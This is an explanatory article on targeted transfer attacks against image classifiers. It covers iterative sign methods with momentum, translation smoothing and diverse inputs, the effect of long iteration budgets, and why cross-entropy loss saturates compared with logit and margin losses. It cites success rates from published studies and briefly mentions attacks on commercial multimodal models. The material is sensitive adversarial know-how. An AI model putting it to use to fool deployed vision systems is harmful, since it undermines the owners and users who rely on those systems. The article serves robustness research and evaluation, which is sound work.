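# Long iteration budgets and logit or margin losses in targeted transfer attacks on image classifiers

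## What is a targeted transfer attack, and how is one computed?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In image classification, the input is a photograph and the model is a neural network that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. The alteration, called the perturbation, changes the pixels so slightly that a person may see no difference. In a targeted transfer attack, the attacker faces two further difficulties: the image must be misclassified as one particular class, and the attacker cannot inspect the network.

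Targeted attacks are harder than non-targeted ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, define a non-targeted attack as one that aims for any incorrect label, and a targeted attack as one that aims for a specific class. The difference matters a great deal on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of this research, because many of its 1,000 classes are similar. A non-targeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. A targeted attack may have to change it from a sled dog to an aeroplane.

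An attacker who holds a network's weights can compute directly how each pixel affects its output. An attacker with the second handicap, who has neither the weights nor the chance to send trial images, has to work on another network and hope that the result carries over. It often does, at least for non-targeted attacks, and researchers call this property transferability. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) attributes it to different networks learning similar decision boundaries around the same image. The network on which the attacker computes the perturbation is the surrogate model, and the unseen network that receives the finished image is the victim model. Some papers, including *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), call the victim the "target model", which can be confusing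 because the target in a targeted attack is a class.

Without a limit, the attacker could paste in a picture of an aeroplane. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, caps the change to every colour value of every pixel. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget is 16, about 6% of the range. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments at or below 16 because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. The altered image $x'$ must satisfy $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original and $\|x'-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value.

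### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

To steer an image towards a class, the attacker needs a number that measures how far away that class still is. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_j$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Cross-entropy, the loss that most networks minimise during training, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired class. For a target class $t$ it is

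$$J = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Suppose a network has three classes and gives a photograph the logits 4 for dog, 1 for aeroplane and 0 for teapot. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the cross-entropy for aeroplane is 3.07. If a perturbation raises only the aeroplane logit, to 6, the probability of aeroplane becomes 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. A targeted attack with aeroplane as its target lowers this loss. A non-targeted attack usually raises the cross-entropy of the true class, regardless of which other class becomes more likely.

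### The iterative sign attack

The standard procedure is the iterative fast gradient sign method, or I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced by repeating an earlier one-step method (FGSM) with smaller steps. In its targeted form it starts from the original image, $x'_0 = x$, and repeats

$$x'_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x'_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_i, y_t))\big\},$$

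where $y_t$ is the target class and $\alpha$ the step size.

In each iteration of this formula, the attacker feeds the current image to the surrogate and computes the gradient $\nabla_x J$, which gives the rate at which the loss would change as each colour value increased. For a colour image 299 pixels square, the gradient contains 268,203 numbers. The attacker keeps only the sign of each number and moves the corresponding colour value by $\alpha$ in the opposite direction to lower the loss. Finally, the clipping function brings any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original or outside the range 0 to 255 back within those limits.

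Suppose a colour value starts at 120, with a budget of 16 and a step size of 2. If its gradient is positive, the first step lowers it to 118. If the next seven gradients are also positive, it reaches 104, where it can only stay or rise again. Eight steps are therefore enough to use up the whole budget. A longer run searches for a better arrangement of increases and decreases across the image within the same budget.

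Taking the sign of the gradient moves a pixel that hardly matters as far as one that matters a lot. This suits the budget, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the best move would be to change every value by the full amount allowed, in whichever direction helps. The loss is not linear over large distances, so many small steps fit the surrogate better than one big one. Kurakin and colleagues chose the number of steps by a rule of thumb that gives 20 at a budget of 16.

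### Momentum, translation smoothing and diverse inputs

I-FGSM almost always fools the surrogate, but its images often fail to transfer to other networks. Dong and colleagues ran an untargeted version for 10 steps on Inception-v3. The resulting images fooled that network every time but fooled the related Inception-v4 only 22.8% of the time. The one-step method, though much weaker on the surrogate, reached 28.2% on Inception-v4. They attribute this to overfitting, in which the iterations exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that other networks do not share. They compare computing an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogate as the training data and transfer as generalisation. By this analogy, remedies for overfitting in training should also improve transfer, and the three additions to I-FGSM that have become standard all fit the analogy to some degree.

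Momentum (MI) replaces the current gradient with a running total:

$$g_{i+1} = \mu\, g_i + \frac{\nabla_x J(x'_i, y_t)}{\|\nabla_x J(x'_i, y_t)\|_1}, \qquad x'_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{i+1})\}$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Dong and colleagues divide by it because gradients vary widely in size from step to step, and a few large ones would otherwise dominate the total. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. They found the best transfer near $\mu = 1$, where the total is the plain sum of all normalised gradients so far. Momentum is meant to keep the direction of movement steady and carry the image past poor local optima that exist only on the surrogate. With momentum, successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions, and the success rate on Inception-v4 in the same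 non-targeted experiment rose from 22.8% to 48.8%.

Translation smoothing (TI) comes from Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They wanted a perturbation that would still work if the image shifted by a few pixels, and so would depend less on exactly where the surrogate looks. The direct way is to minimise a weighted sum of losses over shifted copies,

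$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x'), y_t),$$

where $T_{ij}$ moves the image by $i$ pixels one way and $j$ the other, each between $-k$ and $k$. That takes $(2k+1)^2$ gradients per step. The shortcut rests on the fact that convolutional networks react in nearly the same way to an object a few pixels to the left or right. If the gradient at a shifted copy is about equal to the gradient at the original, the attacker can compute one gradient, shift it back by each amount and average the results. Averaging shifted copies with fixed weights is the same operation as convolving with a small grid of weights, the kernel $W$. The update becomes

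$$x'_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(W * \nabla_x J(x'_i, y_t))\},$$

which amounts to blurring the gradient before taking its sign. With a kernel 15 pixels wide, one gradient does the work of 225. To justify the approximation Dong and colleagues shifted 1,000 images by up to 10 pixels and found that the average loss changed smoothly on four networks. This is reassuring, though it tests the loss and the derivation needs the gradients to agree as well.

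The best width depends on the victim model. Dong and colleagues designed the method to attack defended networks, which base their decisions on different parts of the image than ordinary networks do. Against defended networks, the success rate rose until the width reached about 15. For victims without defences they used 7, and later work on targeted attacks reduced it to 5.

Diverse inputs (DI) alter the image itself before each gradient. In the version of Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, the attacker enlarges the 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 and pads it with zeros, at a random position, to exactly 330. This happens with probability $p$, which they set to 0.5, and otherwise the image goes in unchanged:

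$$x'_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(T(x'_i; p), y_t))\}$$

Here $T$ is the random transformation. It resizes only the copy that enters the surrogate, and the gradient passes back through the resizing to the original pixels, so the finished image keeps its dimensions. The idea is data augmentation, in which a network is trained on cropped and resized photographs so that it does not memorise them. Xie and colleagues also tried rotation and flipping, and found that resizing with padding gave the best transfer. Unlike TI, which uses a fixed kernel, DI draws a new transformation at every step, and this discourages perturbations that depend on one exact alignment of pixels. DI is still in general use, although *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that the resizing can harm transfer when the surrogate has been trained to resist attacks.

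All three fit into one loop:

$$g_{i+1} = \mu\, g_i + \frac{W * \nabla_x J(T(x'_i; p), y_t)}{\|W * \nabla_x J(T(x'_i; p), y_t)\|_1}, \qquad x'_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{i+1})\}$$

At each step, the attacker transforms the image at random, computes the gradient on the surrogate, blurs it, normalises it, adds it to the running total and moves every colour value by $\alpha$ according to the sign of that total. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, call this combination TMDI, while some other papers call it DTMI. TMDI needs no training and no data beyond the one image. The loss $J$ is used in only one place, so researchers can replace cross-entropy without changing the rest of the loop, which makes TMDI a convenient baseline for comparing losses.

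### The usual test

Most experiments use images from a contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the organisers gathered photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a trained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. The development set, which contestants received at the start, holds 1,000 images, each with an assigned target class. Because the targets are fixed, research groups that test different attacks on this set are at least trying to get the same images misclassified as the same targets.

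Zhao and colleagues set the rest of the protocol that many later papers follow. They used images 299 pixels square, a perturbation budget of 16, a step size of 2 and four networks chosen for their different designs. VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers. ResNet-50 adds shortcuts that carry a signal past several layers, and DenseNet-121 takes this further by passing each layer's output to all the later layers in its block. Inception-v3 runs filters of several sizes side by side. Each network serves as the surrogate for attacks on the other three, which gives twelve surrogate-victim pairs.

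The targeted transfer success rate measures an attack by the share of altered images that the victim classifies as the target class. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. With 1,000 images, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so differences of a point or two between attacks mean little. Gu and colleagues describe the fooling rate, which is the same share taken only among images that already fool the surrogate. The two rates are nearly equal for targeted attacks that run long enough to succeed on the surrogate almost every time.

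*SCOOTER* (2025), which proposes a way of evaluating attacks with human judges, describes the image set as the predominant choice in the field but objects that some pictures carry watermarks or look edited. It also warns against using images that the victim model misclassifies before they are altered, since these can count as successes even if the attack has no effect. They inflate non-targeted scores more than targeted ones, because the model's wrong label is rarely the assigned target.

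### What researchers believed by 2020

By 2020 the accepted view was that non-targeted examples transfer readily and targeted ones hardly at all. This view came largely from *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which tested 100 images on five networks. Non-targeted images computed on one network cut the accuracy of the others to between 5% and 39%, while targeted images produced the chosen label on another network 0% to 4% of the time. The attacks changed the images more than a budget of 16 allows, by a root-mean-square of about 23 per colour value, and ran for 100 steps of a standard optimiser, but used none of the three additions above. When the images were computed on four networks at once, the fifth gave the target label for 11% to 46% of them, at a still larger distortion. Dong and colleagues later called targeted transfer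 from a single ImageNet network "impossible". Even with six surrogates and a budget of 48, they reached only 11% to 18% on ordinary victims, and below 1% on victims trained to resist attacks. Researchers therefore turned to methods that train extra models for every target class. As Zhao and colleagues recount, the feature distribution attack (FDA) trained a small classifier for each target class at each layer it examined, which would mean 4,000 classifiers for four layers and all of ImageNet. Another method, TTP, trained a separate image-generating network for each class.

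## How many iterations does a targeted attack need?

Many of the experiments that persuaded researchers to train extra models for every target class ran attacks for 20 steps or fewer. Zhao and colleagues found that a non-targeted attack has almost stopped improving by then, while a targeted attack keeps improving for much longer. With cross-entropy loss, most of the gain comes within 100 steps, but with some other losses, or with stronger random transformations of the image, it continues to 300 steps or beyond. In the abstract they posted in February 2021, Zhao and colleagues wrote that researchers had overestimated the difficulty of targeted transfer because of a "blind spot" in how they evaluated attacks.

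Short runs made sense in non-targeted research, where 10 or 20 steps were usual and Dong and colleagues' results had suggested that extra iterations would overfit the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues call it "somewhat understandable" that researchers carried the habit over to targeted attacks. They cite four papers from 2019 and 2020 that did so, including the one that introduced the Po+Trip loss as a replacement for cross-entropy.

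### Success after 20, 100 and 300 steps

Zhao and colleagues ran the TMDI baseline with cross-entropy loss and measured its targeted transfer success rate after 20, 100 and 300 steps. In *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), Weng, Luo and colleagues later ran the same experiment five times and averaged the results. The table gives both sets of success rates, in per cent, for seven of the twelve surrogate-victim pairs.

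| Surrogate → victim | Zhao and colleagues: 20 / 100 / 300 steps | Weng and colleagues: 20 / 100 / 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 27.0 / 40.2 / 42.7 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 17.4 / 27.6 / 29.1 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 2.3 / 4.1 / 4.6 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 12.3 / 17.2 / 18.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 7.7 / 10.8 / 10.9 | 8.6 / 10.5 / 10.9 |
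| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.6 |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 0.6 / 1.3 / 1.9 |

On the easiest pair, ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the longer run added 15.7 percentage points, 12.5 of which came before step 100. The mean success rate over all twelve pairs in Zhao and colleagues' data rose from 6.1% to 9.1% and then to 9.9%. But with VGG-16 as the surrogate, the success rate stayed below 1% however long the attack ran.

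Extra steps help only modestly with cross-entropy. With the logit loss, which maximises the target class's raw score, the success rate on the easiest pair rose from 29.3% at 20 steps to 72.5% at 300. At 20 steps, the two losses differed by only 2.4 points.

The number of iterations also matters in an ensemble attack, which computes the perturbation on several surrogate models at once. Zhao and colleagues tested this on six victim models, each similar in design to some of the surrogates. With cross-entropy loss, the average success rate rose from 51.6% at 20 steps to 87.7% at 100. This gain is much larger than on any single surrogate, though the test is unusually easy.

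Weng and colleagues built on Zhao and colleagues' code, so the close agreement between their results shows that the figures do not depend on a lucky random seed, but any error in the code would appear in both columns. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024) provide somewhat more independent support in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, for which they published their own code. Their cross-entropy attack ran for 200 steps from ResNet-50 and reached 44.9% on DenseNet-121 and 30.5% on VGG-16, both within the margin of error of the 300-step results above. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) also released separate code for *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, and they adopted the same baseline because it performs more stably than plain I-FGSM over many iterations.

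The two groups' results differ in one related experiment, in which both varied how plausible the target was, measured by its rank among the predictions for the original image. For targets ranked 200th, Zhao and colleagues report 49.7% with cross-entropy and Weng and colleagues only 26.9%, although their logit-loss results are almost the same (75.0% and 74.5%). The cause is unclear, and published cross-entropy figures may not all be equally reliable.

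One possible reason targeted attacks converge so much more slowly is that the gradient directions leading to a particular class usually differ between networks, as Wei and colleagues point out. Another is that building up features of the target class may well take longer than disrupting existing features. When Zhao and colleagues started targeted attacks from random noise and put no limit on the perturbation, the finished images showed recognisable traces of the target class. They concluded that targeted transfer relies on features that many networks learn and people can recognise, while a non-targeted attack can succeed by disturbing patterns that mean nothing to a person. Their experiment did not follow the features from step to step, so it did not test whether building them up causes the slow convergence.

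### What the later steps change

Eight steps of size 2 can use up the whole perturbation budget of 16, so the other 292 steps of a 300-step run can only change which colour values go up, which go down and which stay in between. A colour value needs 16 downward steps to move from 16 above the original to 16 below it.

Momentum slows such reversals. At the usual decay factor of 1, the newest gradient contributes only about a hundredth of the running total after 100 steps. One opposing gradient will therefore rarely change the sign of the total, unless the earlier gradients for that colour value have nearly cancelled out. The direction usually reverses only when gradients persistently oppose it.

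This arithmetic suggests why long runs combine well with diverse inputs. When each step applies a new random transformation, the running total comes to resemble an average over many versions of the image, and a longer run includes more versions. Changes that help only at one alignment tend to cancel out, while changes that help at most alignments accumulate. The resemblance is imperfect because the image also changes between steps, so each gradient is computed at a slightly different starting point.

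Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, provide some evidence for this reading. They ran attacks from ResNet-50 for 900 steps against 14 other networks. Average success was 0.8% with momentum and translation smoothing but no random transformation, and rose to 22.4% when they added diverse inputs. They used a calibrated form of cross-entropy designed to keep improving over long runs, so the failure without transformations can hardly be due to the loss levelling off early. Extra steps seem to help little unless the surrogate receives a somewhat different image at each one.

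Several transformation methods normally average the gradients of multiple altered copies of the image before each step. Peng and colleagues got better results by using one copy per step and taking more steps. This suggests that updating the image after each gradient sample is more useful than estimating the gradient more accurately at one point.

### Step size

The number of steps does not by itself determine how far an attack can move the image. Weng and colleagues describe the original I-FGSM convention, in which the step size equals the budget divided by the number of steps:

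$$\alpha = \frac{\epsilon}{T}$$

With an iteration budget of $T = 20$ and a perturbation limit of 16, each step changes a colour value by 0.8. The value reaches the limit only if all 20 steps go in the same direction. If 15 go one way and five the other, it ends 8 away from the original, half the permitted change.

At a step size of 2, the same 15 steps one way and five back could leave the value anywhere from 6 to 16 away from where it started, depending on their order, because clipping discards any movement past the limit. Twenty steps can cover a total distance of 40 instead of 16. The 20-step figures in the table come from attacks with a step size of 2, so they may make the older practice look better than it was. Experiments that followed the convention combined a short run with smaller steps.

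Zhao and colleagues found that changing the step size in targeted attacks made little difference with any of the three losses they compared, though larger steps were slightly better. Earlier non-targeted research had found that larger steps improve transfer, apparently because they help the attack escape poor local optima. But Zhao and colleagues ran 300 steps by default, which is long enough for even small steps to move a colour value across the whole permitted range. Their result is good evidence that the exact step size matters little in a long run, but weaker evidence about a short run such as 20 steps of 0.8.

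### The earliest failures

Liu and colleagues' near-zero results from 2016, the oldest evidence against targeted transfer, came from runs of 100 steps, so the criticism that attacks were stopped too early does not apply to them. Zhao and colleagues' cross-entropy attack had reached 39.4% on its best pair by step 100, close to its eventual 42.6%. Zhao and colleagues do not include Liu and colleagues among the researchers they criticise for running too few iterations.

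The lack of random transformations is a better explanation for the near-zero results. Liu and colleagues' experiment predates diverse inputs, and Zhao and colleagues found that diverse inputs alone produced substantial targeted transfer, whereas momentum or translation smoothing alone made little difference. The 0.8% that Peng and colleagues obtained after 900 steps without a transformation also supports this explanation. The experiments differ in their networks, optimisers and images, so comparing them cannot show exactly how much of the improvement came from transformations and how much from more iterations. Still, Zhao and colleagues' attack reached 26.9% on its best pair at 20 steps, so for cross-entropy at least, much of the improvement came before the additional iterations.

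### Comparing attacks that have not converged

Suppose one attack reaches a 40% success rate within 20 steps and then stops improving, while another reaches 30% in 20 steps and 70% in 300. A comparison at 20 steps favours the first attack, even though the second succeeds far more often when given 300. Researchers who compare attacks after only a few steps may mistake faster progress for a stronger attack.

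In the easy ensemble test, Po+Trip beat cross-entropy at 20 steps but lost to it at 100. Zhao and colleagues conclude that comparing attacks before they converge is not meaningful and can mislead.

Zhao and colleagues take the principle of running attacks to convergence from research on defences. In their 2019 guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues warn that researchers often limit an attack's iterations without checking that it has converged. An attack that stops too soon makes the defence look stronger than it is. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated several advanced defences simply by increasing the number of iterations. Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers studying transfer had made a similar error, stopping attacks too soon and mistaking the weak results for a limit on what transfers between networks.

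Zhao and colleagues also argue, citing earlier work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, that it makes little sense to assume an attacker is limited to fewer than several thousand iterations. In a transfer attack, extra steps take only time on the attacker's own hardware, and the victim model's owner cannot prevent them. A 20-step limit might suit someone who must alter a huge number of images with little computation, but it is a poor basis for claiming that targeted attacks do not transfer.

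However, this principle is harder to apply to transfer than to defences. A researcher who attacks a known network can watch the loss and stop when it no longer falls. In a transfer attack, more steps can improve the loss on the surrogate while lowering the success rate on the victim, as happened when Dong and colleagues went from one step to ten. Convergence on the surrogate therefore doesn't prove that transfer has peaked. Because the attacker cannot see the victim's outputs, they have to choose the number of steps beforehand, perhaps by testing finished images on other networks.

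An equal number of steps does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Peng and colleagues timed 900-step attacks and found that one using diverse inputs took 0.29 seconds per image, while one using Admix, which mixes in parts of other images, took 4.99 seconds. They also warn that the best settings for a transformation depend on the number of steps, since stronger transformations may need more steps to converge. They could tune their own method only for a particular number of steps. Raising the limit from 20 to 900 steps reduces the problem of unfinished attacks but does not eliminate it.

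### Runs of more than 300 steps

Zhao and colleagues chose 300 steps to ensure convergence, which looks like more than cross-entropy with diverse inputs needs. On their best pair, the last 200 steps added 3.2 points. Other combinations of loss and transformation take longer to level off.

Peng and colleagues found significant gains beyond 300 steps when they used strong transformations. The gains were especially large for their own method, S4ST, which randomly rescales parts of the image and averaged 79.8% at 900 steps. More varied transformations produce more varied gradients, so the attack needs more steps to find a stable direction. The right number of iterations therefore depends on how much randomness the attacker introduces.

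*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a plateau near 300 steps in attacks on six commercial models that process both images and text. The mean success rate was 69.5% at 100 steps, 85.5% at 300 and 84.5% at 500. These results are only loosely comparable to those for image classifiers, because the tests used 100 image pairs per model and an attack that imitates the features of a target image.

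Non-targeted attacks level off sooner, though not always within 20 steps. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) ran non-targeted I-FGSM from an ordinary ResNet-50 against eight victims, and success reached its maximum at around 50 steps on all of them. The perturbation budget was 4 and each step was a tenth of it, so ten steps could reach the limit and 50 steps covered five times the budget. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, 300 steps of size 2 covered 37.5 times their budget. The difference between the two kinds of attack is therefore even larger relative to the budget than in number of steps.

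More steps can also lower the success rate. Gubri and colleagues' method replaces the single surrogate with a collection of networks obtained by training it a little further. At 50 steps, this attack's success rate was already falling against two Inception networks, but was at its peak against victims related to the surrogate. Because a real attacker would not know the victim's design, they used the same number of steps for all eight victims. They chose 50, which favoured the single surrogate over their own method.

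### Computing cost

Each step requires a forward pass through the surrogate to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) estimates that an attack of 20 to 100 steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image once. At the same rate, 300 steps would take about as much computation as 600 classifications.

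Zhao and colleagues needed only about three seconds per image to run 300 steps on a Tesla P100 graphics processor, processing 20 images at a time. At that rate, the full set of 1,000 images would take about 50 minutes for each surrogate, compared with a little over three minutes for 20 steps. The extra time is inconvenient for a researcher comparing dozens of methods, but it hardly matters to an attacker working on a single image.

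Newer hardware has made long runs even faster. Peng and colleagues report 0.29 seconds for 900 steps on an RTX 4090, which is about 30 times faster per step than Zhao and colleagues' runs. Some of that difference probably comes from other details of the set-up and from the smaller images, which are 224 pixels square and have little more than half as many pixels as those Zhao and colleagues used. Even so, computing time is no longer a strong reason to stop at 20 steps.

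Some of the computation may also be redundant. Hou and colleagues found that the internal signals of a small network, ResNet-18, soon became very similar from one step of an ordinary attack to the next. They save time by reusing a layer's earlier output when its input has barely changed. They did not test transfer, and the saving might be smaller with diverse inputs, because random resizing changes the surrogate's input at every step.

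### Fine-tuning a finished image

A way to improve transfer with less computation is to stop the main attack somewhat early and run a few steps on a different objective. Zeng and colleagues compared 200 ordinary steps with 160 followed by ten steps of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning changes the features in one of the surrogate's middle layers. These features are less specific than the final class scores and are thought to be more likely to resemble features in other networks.

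In the version called feature-space fine-tuning, or FFT, the attacker first estimates how much each feature contributes to the target class. To do this, the attacker hides random parts of the altered image, computes the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the features, and combines the results over many such copies. The same procedure on the original image shows which features support its original class. The attacker then combines the two sets of weights:

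$$\bar\Delta = \bar\Delta^{x',t} - \beta\,\bar\Delta^{x,o}$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image, $t$ the target class, $x$ the original image and $o$ its original class. Zeng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2. The ten fine-tuning steps increase the sum of the features weighted by $\bar\Delta$ while keeping the image within the same perturbation budget. They strengthen features that contribute to the target class and weaken those that contribute to the original class.

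Zeng and colleagues noticed that during these steps the image tends to circle the edge of a high-transfer region without settling in the middle. Their version, averaging along fine-tuning (AaF), therefore averages the images from these steps, giving more weight to later ones. They also hide larger patches of the image and smooth the feature weights, so the averaging may not account for all of the improvement over FFT.

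When cross-entropy attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the success rate was 44.9% with 200 ordinary steps, 60.4% with FFT and 66.3% with AaF. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, the rates were 11.3%, 34.8% and 50.3%. The gains were smaller for attacks that were already strong. With the logit loss, AaF raised the rate on the first pair from 70.0% to 78.6%.

Fine-tuning does not always help. When Zeng and colleagues used a surrogate trained to resist attacks, FFT lowered the logit attack's success on DenseNet-121 from 78.6% to 76.0%. The extra gradients needed to estimate the feature weights also offset some of the 30 steps saved, though Zeng and colleagues describe the overhead of AaF as negligible.

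With cross-entropy, the ordinary attack gains only about three points on DenseNet-121 between 100 and 300 steps. Ten steps towards a different objective, with the same surrogate and perturbation budget, add around 20 points, so cross-entropy itself must cause much of the plateau.

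## Why does cross-entropy stop improving the attack?

Cross-entropy's gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds, and this vanishing gradient is the usual explanation for why the attack stops improving. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020) gave it as a reason for replacing cross-entropy with the Po+Trip loss. Later work on other losses repeated it, and *Everywhere Attack* (2025) still lists vanishing gradients among the difficulties particular to targeted attacks. But the iterative sign attack discards the gradient's size, so it isn't obvious why the shrinking should matter.

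### How the gradient shrinks

Cross-entropy for a target class $t$ is $J = -z_t + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. With respect to the target's logit, the derivative of the first term is $-1$ and that of the second is $e^{z_t}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, the target's softmax probability. A rival's logit appears only in the second term. The derivatives are therefore

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i \quad (i \neq t).$$

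In the earlier example, a photograph has logits of 4 for dog, 1 for aeroplane and 0 for teapot, and the target is aeroplane. The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to these logits are 0.936 for dog, −0.953 for aeroplane and 0.017 for teapot. To lower the loss, the attack should raise the aeroplane logit and lower the other two, mainly dog. Once the aeroplane logit has reached 6, the derivatives are 0.119, −0.121 and 0.002, about an eighth of their original size. When it reaches 14, ten above dog, none exceeds 0.00005 in magnitude.

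Cross-entropy is strongest at the start of the attack. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, note that while the surrogate is still confident in the original class, the gradient lowers that class's logit and raises the target's, both at nearly full strength. Early progress is therefore faster than with a loss that only raises the target logit.

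A non-targeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the true class $y$. The derivative, $p_y - 1$, is near zero while the surrogate assigns $y$ a probability close to 1, and it approaches −1 as the attack succeeds. Because the gradient grows as the attack succeeds, a gradient that vanishes late in the run is a problem for targeted attacks in particular.

Weng and colleagues carry the derivation one layer further back. The last layer of a classifier computes each logit from a list of features $\phi$, using a weight vector $W_i$ and a constant $b_i$ for each class: $z_i = W_i^\top\phi + b_i$. The gradient with respect to the features is

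$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi} = -\sum_{i \neq t} p_i\,(W_t - W_i).$$

Each term in the sum widens the target logit's lead over one rival class. The lead has a constant gradient, $W_t - W_i$, so it's as easy to widen in feature space at the end of the run as at the start. Cross-entropy multiplies that gradient by the rival's probability, which shrinks during the run.

The cross-entropy gradient shrinks sooner when the target class has fewer strong rivals. At a logit margin of $m$, the single rival in a two-class problem has a probability of $1/(1+e^m)$, while 999 equally strong rivals in a 1,000-class problem have a combined probability of $999/(999+e^m)$.

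| Logit margin | Probability left to one rival | Probability left to 999 equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 0.0002% |

Weng and colleagues put the start of saturation at a margin of about 6, which is right for two classes. If the target competes with 999 other classes that all have equal logits, its margin must be larger by $\log 999$, or about 6.9, to reach the same probability. At a margin of 6, its probability would be only 29%. On real photographs, a few of the other classes usually have much higher logits than the rest, so saturation starts somewhere between the two cases.

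### The margin levels off near 10

Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of 50 random images that they attacked on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the logits of the target and its two strongest rivals all rose quickly during the first few iterations, and the target's lead widened. The margin, measured as the target's average lead over its 20 strongest rivals, then levelled off at around 10, so the lead over the strongest one must have been somewhat smaller. After that, the logits fell together and the gap between them stayed roughly constant.

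The target's logit can fall during an attack meant to promote the target because cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. If every logit drops by 5, the probabilities and the loss stay the same. Once the target's lead is large enough, keeping its logit high therefore does not lower the loss. This explains why the logits could fall, but not why they fell instead of rising or staying the same.

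Cross-entropy stops improving the attack once the surrogate assigns nearly all its probability to the target class. Zhao and colleagues plotted the loss during attacks on 100 random images, also on ResNet-50, and found that cross-entropy quickly approached zero. The victim model may still not classify the image as the target, because its class boundaries lie elsewhere. Weng and colleagues argue that a wider margin on the surrogate would move more images across the victim's boundaries.

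### Why should size matter to a sign attack?

A smaller gradient cannot by itself slow down plain I-FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign. If all the gradients shrink by a factor of a thousand, their signs don't change and the attack takes the same step.

The gradient's size could still matter indirectly. With momentum, a large early gradient could outweigh a small late one, and a computer might round very small gradients to zero. The gradient might also change direction as it shrinks, in which case the change of direction would be the real reason the attack stops improving.

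### Momentum and "noise curing"

Suppose the decay factor is 1 and each gradient is half the size of the one before. If the first gradient pushes a colour value up with strength 1, the later ones can push it down with strengths of at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These add up to less than 1, so the running total stays positive and the attack never starts pushing the value down. Because the early gradients dominate the total, successive perturbations become nearly identical, and the attack can no longer adjust as it approaches the target class. Li and colleagues call this "noise curing".

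Normalised momentum, which divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, prevents this. Inertia still builds up over a long run, but it comes from the number of steps and would be the same for any loss.

The published formulas differ on this point. The momentum method that won both attack tracks of the 2017 contest normalises each gradient, and the contest report by Kurakin and colleagues adds that other norms would work too. Zhao and colleagues give the same normalised formula. Li and colleagues also give it when they describe earlier attacks, but the listing of their own algorithm updates the total by

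$$g_{i+1} = \mu\, g_i + \nabla_x L,$$

with no division. If Zhao and colleagues' program follows their printed formula, then shrinking gradients cannot have slowed their cross-entropy attack through momentum. Programs do sometimes depart from the formulas in their papers, and running the same attack with and without the division would settle the question.

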